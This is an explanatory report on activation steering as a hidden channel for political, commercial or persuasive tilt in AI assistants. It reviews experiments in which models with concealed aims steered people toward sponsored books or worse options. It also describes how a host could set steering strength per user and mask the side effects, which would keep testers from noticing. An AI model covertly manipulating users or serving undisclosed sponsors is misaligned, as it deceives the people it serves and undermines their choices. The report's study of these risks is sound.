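# Undisclosed activation steering as a channel for hidden influence on users

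## What activation steering is and why users cannot see it

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it is running. An engineer finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with some trait, such as terseness or cheerfulness, and adds a measured amount of it as the model computes each word. This does not alter the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers fixed by training, or the text of the conversation. Researchers use the method to study how models work internally, to make them more truthful and to change what they refuse. The same operation could in principle make an assistant favor a political party or a brand, or encourage a purchase, and nothing on the user's screen would show it.

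There is no public record of a company secretly steering a deployed assistant for political or commercial ends. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, the consultant Camargo (2026) explains how such a system would work, and states explicitly that the argument shows this is feasible, not that any company has done it.

### From text to the next word

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Each layer revises the lists, using information from earlier tokens, and passes them to the next. These lists are the model's activations. By the middle layers, a token's activation reflects the topic, language and tone of the passage as well as the token itself.

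After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(w) is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the scores are exponentiated, small changes in them can shift the probabilities a fair amount. If two brand names are the only likely candidates and have equal scores, raising one score by 0.5 moves the split from 50–50 to roughly 62–38. Both names still appear regularly, so no single answer looks odd.

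Activation steering adds one line of arithmetic partway up the stack:

h′ = h + αv

Here, h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, the steering vector v is a fixed list of numbers of the same length, and α is a number that sets the strength. The next layer receives h′ instead of h. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, as Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) explain in describing EasySteer, an open software package for steering. At that step, nothing below the chosen layer changes, and the layers above run their usual computation on the altered input.

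That last detail separates steering from boosting certain words. The vector contains no words. A "cheerful" vector raises the scores of different tokens in a weather report than in a condolence note, because the upper layers combine the vector with whatever else is in the activation. Xu and colleagues show this with deliberately crude demonstrations. Under one vector, a model asked to comfort someone whose dog had died described the loss as a joyful occasion, and under another it said the capital of the UK was Paris.

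### Finding the vector

The usual recipe is subtraction. An engineer collects texts that show the trait and texts that lack it, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and takes the difference between the two averages:

v = (average h over texts with the trait) − (average h over texts without it)

Averaging cancels out the variation among texts within each set and leaves the differences that consistently separate the sets. These are the trait and, if the engineer matched the examples poorly, some accidental differences.

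Making a steering vector takes little data. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used 50 synthetic examples on each side of the contrast. The blogger Goedecke, in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, describes an even simpler method, which is to run a hundred prompts through the model twice, adding the words "respond tersely" the second time, and subtract one set of activations from the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) specifies its procedure in full. The researchers split 100 items evenly between training and testing, subtracted the average activation of one kind of response from that of the other, and scaled the result to unit length to get a vector v. They then added v, multiplied by a strength α, at layer 40 and at every token position, leaving half the network's layers to act on the change. They always took the most probable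 next token, so that only α could account for a difference between two outputs, and they ran α = 0 as a control.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes two more elaborate families of methods. One learns the intervention by optimisation. The other derives it from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features that people can often interpret. In one evaluation the paper cites, the autoencoder vectors steered less well than those made by plain subtraction.

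Activation steering is also unreliable. Fan and colleagues generated about 1.4 million steered answers on three small models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 traits and a wide range of strengths. With too little strength the trait did not appear, and with too much the answer became incoherent. Vectors from plain subtraction produced a coherent answer with the intended trait in only 16 to 22 percent of attempts, depending on the model. That figure averages over every strength tested, including many that nobody would deploy, so it understates what an engineer could achieve by tuning the strength. Steering toward surface features such as emojis or capital letters succeeded 9 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 27 percent for personas, topics and overall framing. A political or commercial slant seems much closer to framing than to a surface feature, though these experiments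 did not examine such slants separately.

### One request and five places to change the answer

Three parties can affect the answer a user receives. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the operator builds a product with it, such as a shopping assistant or a bank's help desk. The developer and host may be the same company. The inference configuration is everything besides the user's own text that determines the answer: the weights, prompts, any steering vectors, sampling settings and serving code.

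Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant which laptop to buy. The developer shaped the answer months earlier, through training. The operator's software puts a hidden system prompt before the question, perhaps with instructions about tone or which products to favour. It may also search a catalogue and add the documents it finds. The software sends all of this to the host, whose serving engine converts it into tokens and runs them through the model's layers, where a steering vector can be added. After the last layer, the host's code can adjust the scores z(w) before it draws a token. The finished text returns through the operator's software to the user's screen.

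The table compares these five places. The columns on weights and text, and part of the column on cost, come from Camargo. The timings for training, prompting and steering follow Ostermann and colleagues.

| Where the change is made | Do the weights change? | Text left in the model's context | Cost | Speed of making or undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | None | High beforehand (data, computing, staff), nothing extra per answer | Slow to make; full retraining is hard to undo, though small add-on modules detach easily |
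| Hidden system prompt | No | The prompt itself, which users sometimes extract | Low; grows with the length of the prompt | Immediate |
| Retrieved documents | No | The retrieved passages | Low to high; grows with their length | As fast as the operator can change the search or the catalogue |
| Activations | No | None | Low to moderate per answer, plus the work of finding and tuning v | Immediate, and possible for a single request |
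| Word probabilities | No | None | Low to moderate | Immediate |

Training also leaves no text behind, but it is slow and affects everyone who uses the resulting weights. A system prompt is quick and nearly free, but it is readable text in the context, and a persistent user can sometimes coax the model into repeating it. Steering is as quick as a prompt but adds no instructions to the context. Only the steered answer stays in the conversation, and the model processes it again when it writes its next reply. Changing word probabilities shares these properties, but it acts on particular tokens, so it works better for a brand name than for an attitude. An outsider who notices a slant usually cannot tell from the answers alone which of the five methods produced it.

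Steering adds too little time and memory use to deter anyone. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers a model that handles images as well as text, reports that the time for a batch of ten questions rose from 839 to 847 milliseconds, about 1 percent, and that memory use rose by half a gibibyte. Xu and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, where steering one layer cut throughput by about 4 percent on long outputs and 10 percent on short ones.

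Production serving engines make it slightly harder to steer one customer without steering others. As *OrigaMI* (2026) describes, they pack tokens from many requests into one large table of numbers and run it through the model together. They also record the sequence of operations in advance and replay it with fixed shapes and memory addresses, which leaves little room for changes partway through. To steer only one customer, the host has to track which rows belong to that customer. This was an engineering obstacle until recently, but open software now handles it.

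### Who has the access

*Genesis Steering* (2026) notes that steering requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's internals. In practice, whoever runs the weights can steer. For a closed model, that is the developer and any cloud company that serves the model, to the extent that their arrangement gives the cloud company control of the running code. Goedecke gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors. An operator that uses such a model through an API can write the system prompt and choose the documents, but it cannot change the activations unless the host sells that ability as a feature.

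A few hosts have tried selling activation steering. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* covered a test in which Anthropic gave interested developers access to a subset of the internal features of its Claude models. The interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, which it described as the first hosted service of its kind, with support for open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. A February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* marks the company's demo interface and API as deprecated. As of late 2026, operators appear to have no prominent public option for off-the-shelf hosted steering.

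By contrast, steering tools are available for open serving software. The widely used engine vLLM does not by itself let anyone modify a model's internal states, but a plug-in from IBM does. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration file that sets the layers, strength and vector, and each request to a live server can override these settings. The paper presents this as a practical way for providers to change a model's behaviour without taking it out of service for retraining, which would disrupt every customer. A second plug-in, documented in PyPI's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, accepts steering vectors among a request's sampling parameters, which are technical settings separate from the conversation. The rival engine SGLang lets whoever starts the server attach custom code that runs on every pass through chosen parts of the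 model. SGLang's *Model Hooks* lists logging and debugging as uses, but such code can generally replace a layer's output as well as record it. For people running models on their own machines, Goedecke points to DwarfStar 4, a program that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash with steering built in.

An operator can also get around a closed interface by hosting an open-weight model itself. According to ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026), the company Ramp built an internal tool that steers Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B on rented processors. Its engineers had given up on a smaller model that proved unstable, and they tested 1,280 configurations to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. This takes real work, but it is well within the means of an ordinary business. Ramp's tool is for experiments, and there is no sign of any hidden use.

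This division of access can also hide steering from operators and developers. If a host steers the model when handling an operator's traffic, the operator still sees its own prompt go out and a fluent answer come back, as before. A developer may likewise not know that a host is steering its open-weight model while serving it under its original name.

Goedecke gives two reasons to doubt that large developers would use steering: they train models when they want different behaviour, and prompts can more easily do most of what steering can. This seems right for ordinary product work. It is less convincing when a developer wants a change that is temporary, limited to some users or absent from any prompt that might leak, because training and prompting are awkward in those cases. Ostermann and colleagues favour wider use of steering, but warn that applying it dynamically, without changing the weights,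 complicates attribution and accountability.

### Tilt, and two kinds of disclosure

A tilt is a systematic shift in what an assistant says towards a political position, a product or a decision. Any model will sometimes praise one laptop over another, but a tilt is a pattern across many answers. It need not involve any false statements. In Camargo's example, one accurate answer to a question about regulation dwells on consumer protection and accountability, while another dwells on compliance costs and lost flexibility. An intervention that makes the second kind of answer more common has tilted the assistant.

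A company can disclose an intervention in two ways. General disclosure is a published statement that the company uses a certain kind of intervention, for instance in its terms of service or a system card (the technical and safety report that developers release with a model). Per-response disclosure is a notice that an intervention affected the answer the user is reading. A company can provide one without the other. Anthropic's original system card for Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quoted, named steering vectors among the possible methods of a safeguard that users would not see. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

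With only general disclosure, a careful reader learns that some answers may have been altered but cannot tell which. The published statement can also become outdated, because a host can change α between requests without changing the model's name or version. Per-response disclosure avoids both problems, but a notice reaches the user only if the host reports with the answer whether it added a vector, and the operator, which controls the screen, chooses to display that information.

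## How a steering vector can produce a political, commercial or persuasive tilt

Researchers have changed the activations of small open models to steer them toward the political left and right, and on average the text shifted in the intended direction. No published experiment appears to do the same for a named brand, so the evidence for a commercial tilt comes from related methods. Experiments have also shifted qualities related to persuasion, such as emotional tone and use of evidence, often as a by-product of steering for something else.

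### Political slant

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used DW-NOMINATE, an established political science measure that scores each US lawmaker from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. They prompted three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) to write a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. As the models processed these prompts, they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. Llama 2 has 1,024 heads. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a regression that predicts the politician's score from the head's activation. A probe's coefficients are a list of numbers as long as the activation, so they can also serve as a steering vector.

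To test whether the probes had only learned which lawmakers' names go with which scores, the researchers prompted the models to write as 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes had learned something more general than individual lawmakers' scores.

For the steering test, Kim and colleagues added the vectors at between 16 and 96 of the most predictive heads, for every token the model generated. They asked for a short statement on each of nine issues at seven strengths, from −30 (liberal) to +30 (conservative), which gave 1,134 essays across the three models. GPT-4o rated the essays on a seven-point scale. Its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten human raters, who included members of both parties and independents. With 64 or more heads steered,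 the correlation between strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations suggests that the strength setting explains roughly 37 percent of the variation in slant in Llama 2 and 15 percent in the other two. Steering therefore shifted the slant of the average essay, but the strength setting was a poor predictor of the slant of any particular essay.

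The vectors worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. They also worked on two events too recent to be in Llama 2's training data, one of them the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, so the models were not just repeating familiar partisan lines. Interventions in the early and middle layers shifted the text, while those in the later layers had almost no effect.

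In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, labelled only by party, through a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam then trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell Republican from Democratic authors. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one about 94 times in 100. Subtracting one party's average from the other's, which is the usual way to make a steering vector, gave an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer. Partisanship seems to be harder to capture than terseness, and a host that used subtraction might get a noticeably worse vector.

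Tam then pushed the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 prompts on contested subjects, with pushes equal to 15 to 30 percent of the activation's size. Some conclusions reversed. The completion of "Medicare for All would" described comprehensive and more equitable coverage with a leftward push, and a nightmare for taxpayers with a rightward one. In other cases the position stayed the same but the sources changed. Both answers on repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but one quoted a Democratic senator and the other cited medical associations.

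The model also began to invent quotations. At the lowest steering strength tested, it attributed a specific claim about tax increases to a Republican congressman, and Tam could find no source for it. The people quoted are real and usually belong to the political side that fits the quotation, so the fabrications look plausible. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants a discreet tilt, because readers can look up the quotations, while a change of emphasis alone would give them nothing to check.

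Steering also changed the answers to some prompts with no explicit politics. Asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam reports that answers to questions about cars and home energy were unaffected. The printed car answers name different vehicles, a Honda in one and a Tesla and a Toyota in the other, but with only one pair of answers, we can't tell whether the vector caused the difference or it was ordinary variation.

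These results are vivid but hard to quantify, because Tam gives examples without reporting what share of the 150 prompts changed as intended. Some changed in the wrong direction. For example, a rightward push on "Packing the Supreme Court would be" produced a passage defending the constitutionality of a larger court. Tam acknowledges in a follow-up, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), that amplification sometimes produced left-leaning text where right-leaning text was expected, and vice versa.

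In the follow-up, Tam ran 84 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The raw model often gave one-sided answers. The assistant version gave balanced answers on every political prompt, and its scores along the partisan direction fell within a range less than a quarter as wide as the raw model's. But the direction remained, and it is the same one that produced partisan completions when Tam steered along it. So after ordinary training for neutrality, a model can give balanced answers in every test its developer runs and still respond to a political vector added later.

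*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to use pairs of opposed statements to learn separate vectors for separate dimensions of political opinion, instead of one vector for a single left–right axis. A host could in principle use these vectors to shift answers on one kind of question and leave the others alone, which would suit an interest group better than a general shift to the left or right.

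### The model's politics and the user's

A direction that separates Republican from Democratic text could represent either the slant of the model's writing or the model's estimate of the user's politics. Steering along either one could produce the same sentence about Medicare, because the model is writing as a Republican would in the first case and writing what it has learned to give Republicans in the second.

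Kim and colleagues recorded activations while the model was about to speak as a given politician, which comes closer to measuring the model's own slant. Tam instead trained a probe to identify who wrote a tweet the model was reading. Tam interprets the resulting direction as part of the model's representation of its user, and argues that the model reflects the user's inferred identity back at them. That may be right, but the steering experiments can't show whether it is, because they push along one axis and observe only the completion. A cleaner test would vary the user's apparent politics while holding the assistant's words fixed, then vary the politics of the assistant's words while holding the user's fixed, and check whether the two resulting directions differ.

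A steering vector that shifts the model's own slant gives everyone roughly the same lean. If the vector instead shifts the model's guess about the user, the model treats a stranger as a committed partisan. The effect then depends on how it usually responds to such people, which might include flattery, a different vocabulary or extra caution. Models already adapt their answers to cues about who is asking, so a lean that one user notices may be ordinary adaptation rather than steering.

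### Brands and probability placement

Camargo uses the term "probability placement" for undisclosed commercial influence on what a general-purpose assistant is likely to say. The name echoes product placement in films. The assistant becomes more likely to mention the favoured product or list it first. It may also describe the product more favourably, with words such as "reliable" or "easy to integrate", and bring up rivals' drawbacks more often than the product's. Another sign is that the assistant keeps favouring the same brand however the user rephrases the question. The assistant still mentions rivals, so a suspicious user won't find a brand that it refuses to name.

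The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Suppose an assistant names brand A as its top choice in 30 percent of conversations about laptops, and a host shifts the log-odds of that choice by 0.27:

ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85

−0.85 + 0.27 = −0.58

1 / (1 + exp(0.58)) ≈ 0.36

Brand A's share rises from 30 to about 36 percent. That is about 60 extra recommendations per thousand conversations, and the other 940 or so users get the answer they would have got anyway. If brands B and C started at 40 and 30 percent, they fall to about 37 and 27. The same shift has less effect at the extremes, raising a brand from 2 percent to 2.6 or from 90 percent to 92. A small push therefore helps most when a product is already a serious contender, which is also when an extra recommendation looks least strange.

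A host that edits word probabilities can apply a shift like this almost directly when the model is about to name a product. With a steering vector, the host can't set the size of the shift directly, because the vector's effect on the scores varies with the conversation. A strength that adds 0.27 for laptops might add 0.1 for headphones and nothing for printers. The host would have to measure the effect by generating many answers and counting how often the product is named. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that even without steering, whether a brand appears and how high it ranks vary when the same question is repeated, so only sampling can establish the brand's share.

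Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to demonstrating a commercial tilt through activations in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*. They took two features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Google's Gemma 2 9B, one for ice cream and one for lemons, and increased their strengths in steps. The prompt asked for help planning a movie night for eight guests. As the strengths rose, the two foods became more prominent in the shopping advice, and at very high values the text degraded. The test used one prompt and one random seed, and it promoted types of food rather than brands. A model has separate concepts of lemon and lime, but it is unclear whether it represents two competing laptop makers distinctly enough for a vector to favour one without helping the other.

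The same paper suggests how a business might get around that. A platform could train an autoencoder with features that represent individual advertisers, and companies could pay to have their own feature turned up. Or it could learn a vector for each advertiser's preferred style, such as sophistication for a luxury brand, and scale it by what the advertiser bought. One advantage Liu and colleagues list for working with features is that there is no prompt to steal. They also recommend telling users that sponsors have influenced the answer, so this is a proposal for disclosed advertising. The paper's main experiments set each advertiser's influence through prompts, not activations.

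Two other lines of work offer limited evidence that steering could produce a commercial tilt. Language models that grade text tend to favour their own output over other models', and *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used steering vectors at one layer to shift that preference in head-to-head choices. This somewhat resembles choosing between named competitors, though the researchers were trying to remove a bias. Researchers have also steered open models' shopping and travel advice according to broader preferences, such as cost and ambiance. Steering toward expensive options would benefit some companies even without a vector for a specific brand.

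The technique developed for naming specific products adjusts word probabilities. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves the model's weights unchanged, matches the user's question with suitable advertisements, and then monitors the text as the model generates it. If the model happens to begin a sponsored name, and its next token continues that name, the software raises the scores of the tokens that would complete it. The boost fades as the name nears completion or the text moves away from it. A small network sets the size of the boost at every step, and is trained with a reward that rises when a brand appears and falls when the steered distribution diverges from the original.

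That penalty is meant to keep the prose fluent, but it also keeps the edited answer close to what the model would have written, which is what someone hiding the edit would want. The waiting rule also limits the method, since it mainly promotes a brand the model was already about to mention.

An assistant can favour famous brands without any intervention. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that established brands almost completely dominated models' recommendations when competing products were otherwise identical. Once the products differed in quality, the preference disappeared, and the product details explained 82 percent of the variation in recommendations. This hints that a brand vector could sway recommendations among products whose descriptions do not clearly separate them, although the study did not test steering.

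### Persuasive style

A political or commercial tilt changes what the answer favours, while a persuasive tilt may leave the recommendation unchanged but make it more or less forceful through warmth, urgency, certainty or agreement with the user's existing beliefs.

Emotional tone was among the first things researchers steered. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* found, in each of a range of models, a single direction running from negative to positive sentiment, and showed by intervening on it that the models use it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) made vectors by subtracting the activations for one short phrase from those for another, such as "Calm" from "Anger". One of its vectors, built from a phrase about a 9/11 conspiracy, made a model say that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison instead of Hawaii. So a vector meant to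 convey a suspicious attitude can change stated facts as well as tone.

People can make such a vector without any expertise. *Mind the coherence gap* describes Auto Steer, a beta tool from Goodfire that took a plain request such as "be funny" or "answer like a lawyer" and found the features to adjust.

Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, though their aim was to repair steered text, not to make it persuasive. They built vectors for several qualities of an argument, including depth of reasoning, formality and evaluative language, and used them to undo changes caused by other steering. They raised or lowered a quality as needed, and about 78 percent of the corrections succeeded. A host could therefore use the same vectors to steer a sales pitch toward less reasoning and more praise. Nobody has reported trying this, and whether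 it would persuade readers is a separate empirical question.

Adarsh and colleagues name avoiding sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, as a typical reason to steer. Reversing the sign of a vector that reduces agreement may increase it. Likewise, reversing a vector that lowers expressed confidence may raise it. An assistant that sounded slightly more confident whenever a user was close to buying something could benefit a shop even if it favoured no particular brand.

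### Varying the strength by user

The strength α can vary between users. Camargo describes a system that sets α low for people whose profile suggests they would resist the message and high for those who seem receptive. This is feasible, but there is no evidence that any deployed assistant does it.

Serving software can already change a vector's strength on each request. Adarsh and colleagues note that some published methods apply a vector only when the prompt meets a condition. The user's profile could come from an account's purchase history or from the conversation. Tam found that Llama 3.1 8B could name a politician's party from the text of a single tweet 64 percent of the time, even though many of the tweets had nothing partisan in them. Politicians' tweets are probably easier to classify than a question about laptops, but a long conversation contains far more evidence than one tweet.

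In the laptop example, the host could instead apply a shift of 0.54 to half its users, chosen because they are easier to persuade, and no shift to the other half. Brand A's share would rise to about 42 percent in the first group and stay at 30 percent in the second. The average would again be 36 percent, so the advertiser's total would be the same as before, but the whole effect would fall on the more persuadable users. A tester with a blank profile might be placed in the unsteered group and see no effect.

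### What limits the method

Fan and colleagues also tried vectors from trained probes, but these did no better overall than vectors made by plain subtraction, with low average success rates of 11 to 23 percent. Success rose and then fell as strength increased, and the most effective strength differed for each trait. On two of the three models, probe vectors needed roughly twenty times the strength of subtraction vectors for a comparable effect, so an engineer cannot copy a setting from one system to the next.

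Some of that waste is avoidable. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the model's internal state over the first few tokens, whether a steered answer would be too weakly steered, successful or incoherent. The classifier was accurate enough on traits it had never seen to find good steering strengths with a small fraction of the usual work. A company with one message and a lot of traffic could tune its steering far more carefully than a study of 150 traits can.

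Loss of coherence limits the size of any tilt. Kim and colleagues found that beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, the political essays became incoherent or incomplete. Liu and colleagues found a similar limit when they used prompts to set each advertiser's influence. With two restaurants both at maximum, the model wrote disjointed text and claimed that fast food nourishes body and mind. A moderate setting for each gave the best combined value when they weighted both advertisers and the user equally. Language models stood in for all the people in that experiment, so the exact optimum means little, but setting both restaurants to maximum did make the advertising worse.

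Below the ceiling, steering changes qualities of the text that nobody meant to change. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters toward 11 behaviours and scored 15 qualities of the resulting text. Of the 495 combinations, 424 (86 percent) showed a statistically significant shift. Steered answers were more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphors. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, correlated only weakly with these shifts, never above 0.38, so a host that relied on it would miss most of them. The repair described earlier, a second vector that pushes the disturbed quality back, preserved the intended behaviour in about 93 percent of cases. It would work equally well for an honest host and for one trying to hide its tilt.

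The disturbance can affect a model's behaviour as well as its style. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can bring out broader misaligned behaviour, and reviews earlier findings that a vector may weaken or reverse on some inputs. If a vector reversed, a commercial host would promote its client's competitor in some conversations without knowing which. A host steering a shopping agent would face a further difficulty, because researchers have calibrated steering almost entirely on single chat exchanges, while companies increasingly deploy models as agents that use tools over many steps (Pinto, *Present but Rescaled*, 2026).

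Columbia University computer scientist Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the idea behind steering, that a vector's direction represents a concept and its strength sets how much of that concept to add. He trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, with each of four strengths producing only one of them. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model toward their own task but, when added together, steer it toward a third task unrelated to either.

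Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they prove that such directions exist, but a typical political vector may not be one of them. Kim and colleagues saw a fairly steady trend from liberal to conservative across the range they tested, as the simple picture predicts. Hewitt responds to this kind of objection that vectors made by averaging have no better claim to being natural, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural".

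Testing a steering vector at one strength reveals little about its effect at another, which matters if the strength varies by user. A host selling influence to several clients could not assume that their vectors would have a coherent effect when combined. A vector's label is also weak evidence of its function, because a vector that a company documents as "concise tone" could do something else at a strength the documentation doesn't mention.

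### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is usually better than steering at getting a model to show a trait at all. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of how well methods get models to express particular concepts, plain instructions worked better than the steering methods tested. An instruction can also include exceptions ("recommend our laptops, but never to someone who needs a different operating system"), which a fixed vector cannot encode.

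In theory, steering allows finer adjustment than prompting, because its strength is a continuous number, whereas no obvious change in wording would move an effect from 30 percent to 36. Prompts can also have irregular effects as they get stronger. In *Incumbent Advantage*, stronger appeals to authority kept gaining influence over a GPT model, levelled off early with Gemini, and with Claude worked up to a point and then lost force. But given Hewitt's result and the inverted U that Fan and colleagues found, steering's continuous scale seems less of an advantage, because the host has to measure what each setting does with either method.

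Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison for brand names. They observe that models given an advertisement in the prompt often omit the brand or alter its name. On GEM-Bench, a benchmark for advertising in model answers, their adjustment of word probabilities improved the overall score by an average of 14 percent over the strongest competing methods, and used about 22 percent fewer tokens than approaches that write an answer and then rewrite it. This result favours intervening while the model runs, but their method acts on tokens rather than activations, so a host that wanted to sell product mentions would have little reason to begin with a steering vector.

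## How far a hidden tilt moves the people who read it

In randomised experiments, assistants with a hidden aim have changed which products people choose and which advice they prefer, sometimes by tens of percentage points. But participants' views barely changed in an eight-week field test of hidden political argument. None of these experiments appears to have used a steering vector. Most gave a model instructions that participants could not see, so they measure how people respond to tilted text, regardless of the method used to produce it.

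### Eight weeks of political argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of a hidden political tilt in everyday use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

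Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller figure is close to statistical noise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.04 between them before any adjustment for their earlier views. The true effect of the hidden argument could therefore be zero, or perhaps three times the estimate, but it is far below 0.36.

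The large effect of the overt conversation fits earlier research. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had about 77,000 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models prompted to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) puts the average shift at around 10 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and between 36 and 42 percent of its effect remained a month later. Models that included more facts in their answers persuaded more people, while tailoring the argument to the person added little.

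*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) also points to the quantity of information as the mechanism. According to Tadepalli's summary of the paper in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the models moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

In all of this work, researchers recruited people to sit through an argument on a subject the researchers had picked. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same approach with 19,145 participants. After the field experiment, Kalla himself concluded that such studies probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

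### Shopping and personal advice

The commercial results are much larger. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The persuasion came from instructions to the model.

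| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

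The last column shows what share of the books that participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias count as zero.

The headline comparison is between a pushy assistant, at 61.2 percent, and a search page, at 22.4 percent. The better comparison for a hidden tilt is between the two chat versions that differ only in covert persuasion, at 40.7 percent with it and 26.8 percent without. That 14-point gap is still large enough to raise sales of the sponsored books by half.

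The models did this partly by adding caveats to the other books or giving them short, flat descriptions. These two tactics were better predictors of a customer choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others in the openly persuasive version and 29 words longer in the covert version. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Some customers may have both prompted more hedging and been easier to persuade.

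The stakes were low. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book, only 30 to 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. They interpret the similar rates as a sign that the models had created real conviction, but the rates would also be similar if most people hardly cared which book they got. Someone choosing a laptop or a mortgage has more reason to check the advice.

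Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied advice that was bad for the person receiving it. PNAS published the final version in September 2026. The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical decisions, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser.

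Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) compares three advisers. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden prompt that awarded it 100 points for persuading the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The two advisers with hidden aims raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

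An increase in odds sounds larger than the change in the number of people affected. In the preprint's figures for personal problems, the odds of a decision moving to a harmful option rose fivefold, but the share of decisions that did so roughly tripled, from 13 percent with the neutral adviser to 42 percent with the second one. The setting also favoured the adviser, which had the participant's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation about a choice with no real consequences.

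### Suggestions in writing and analysis

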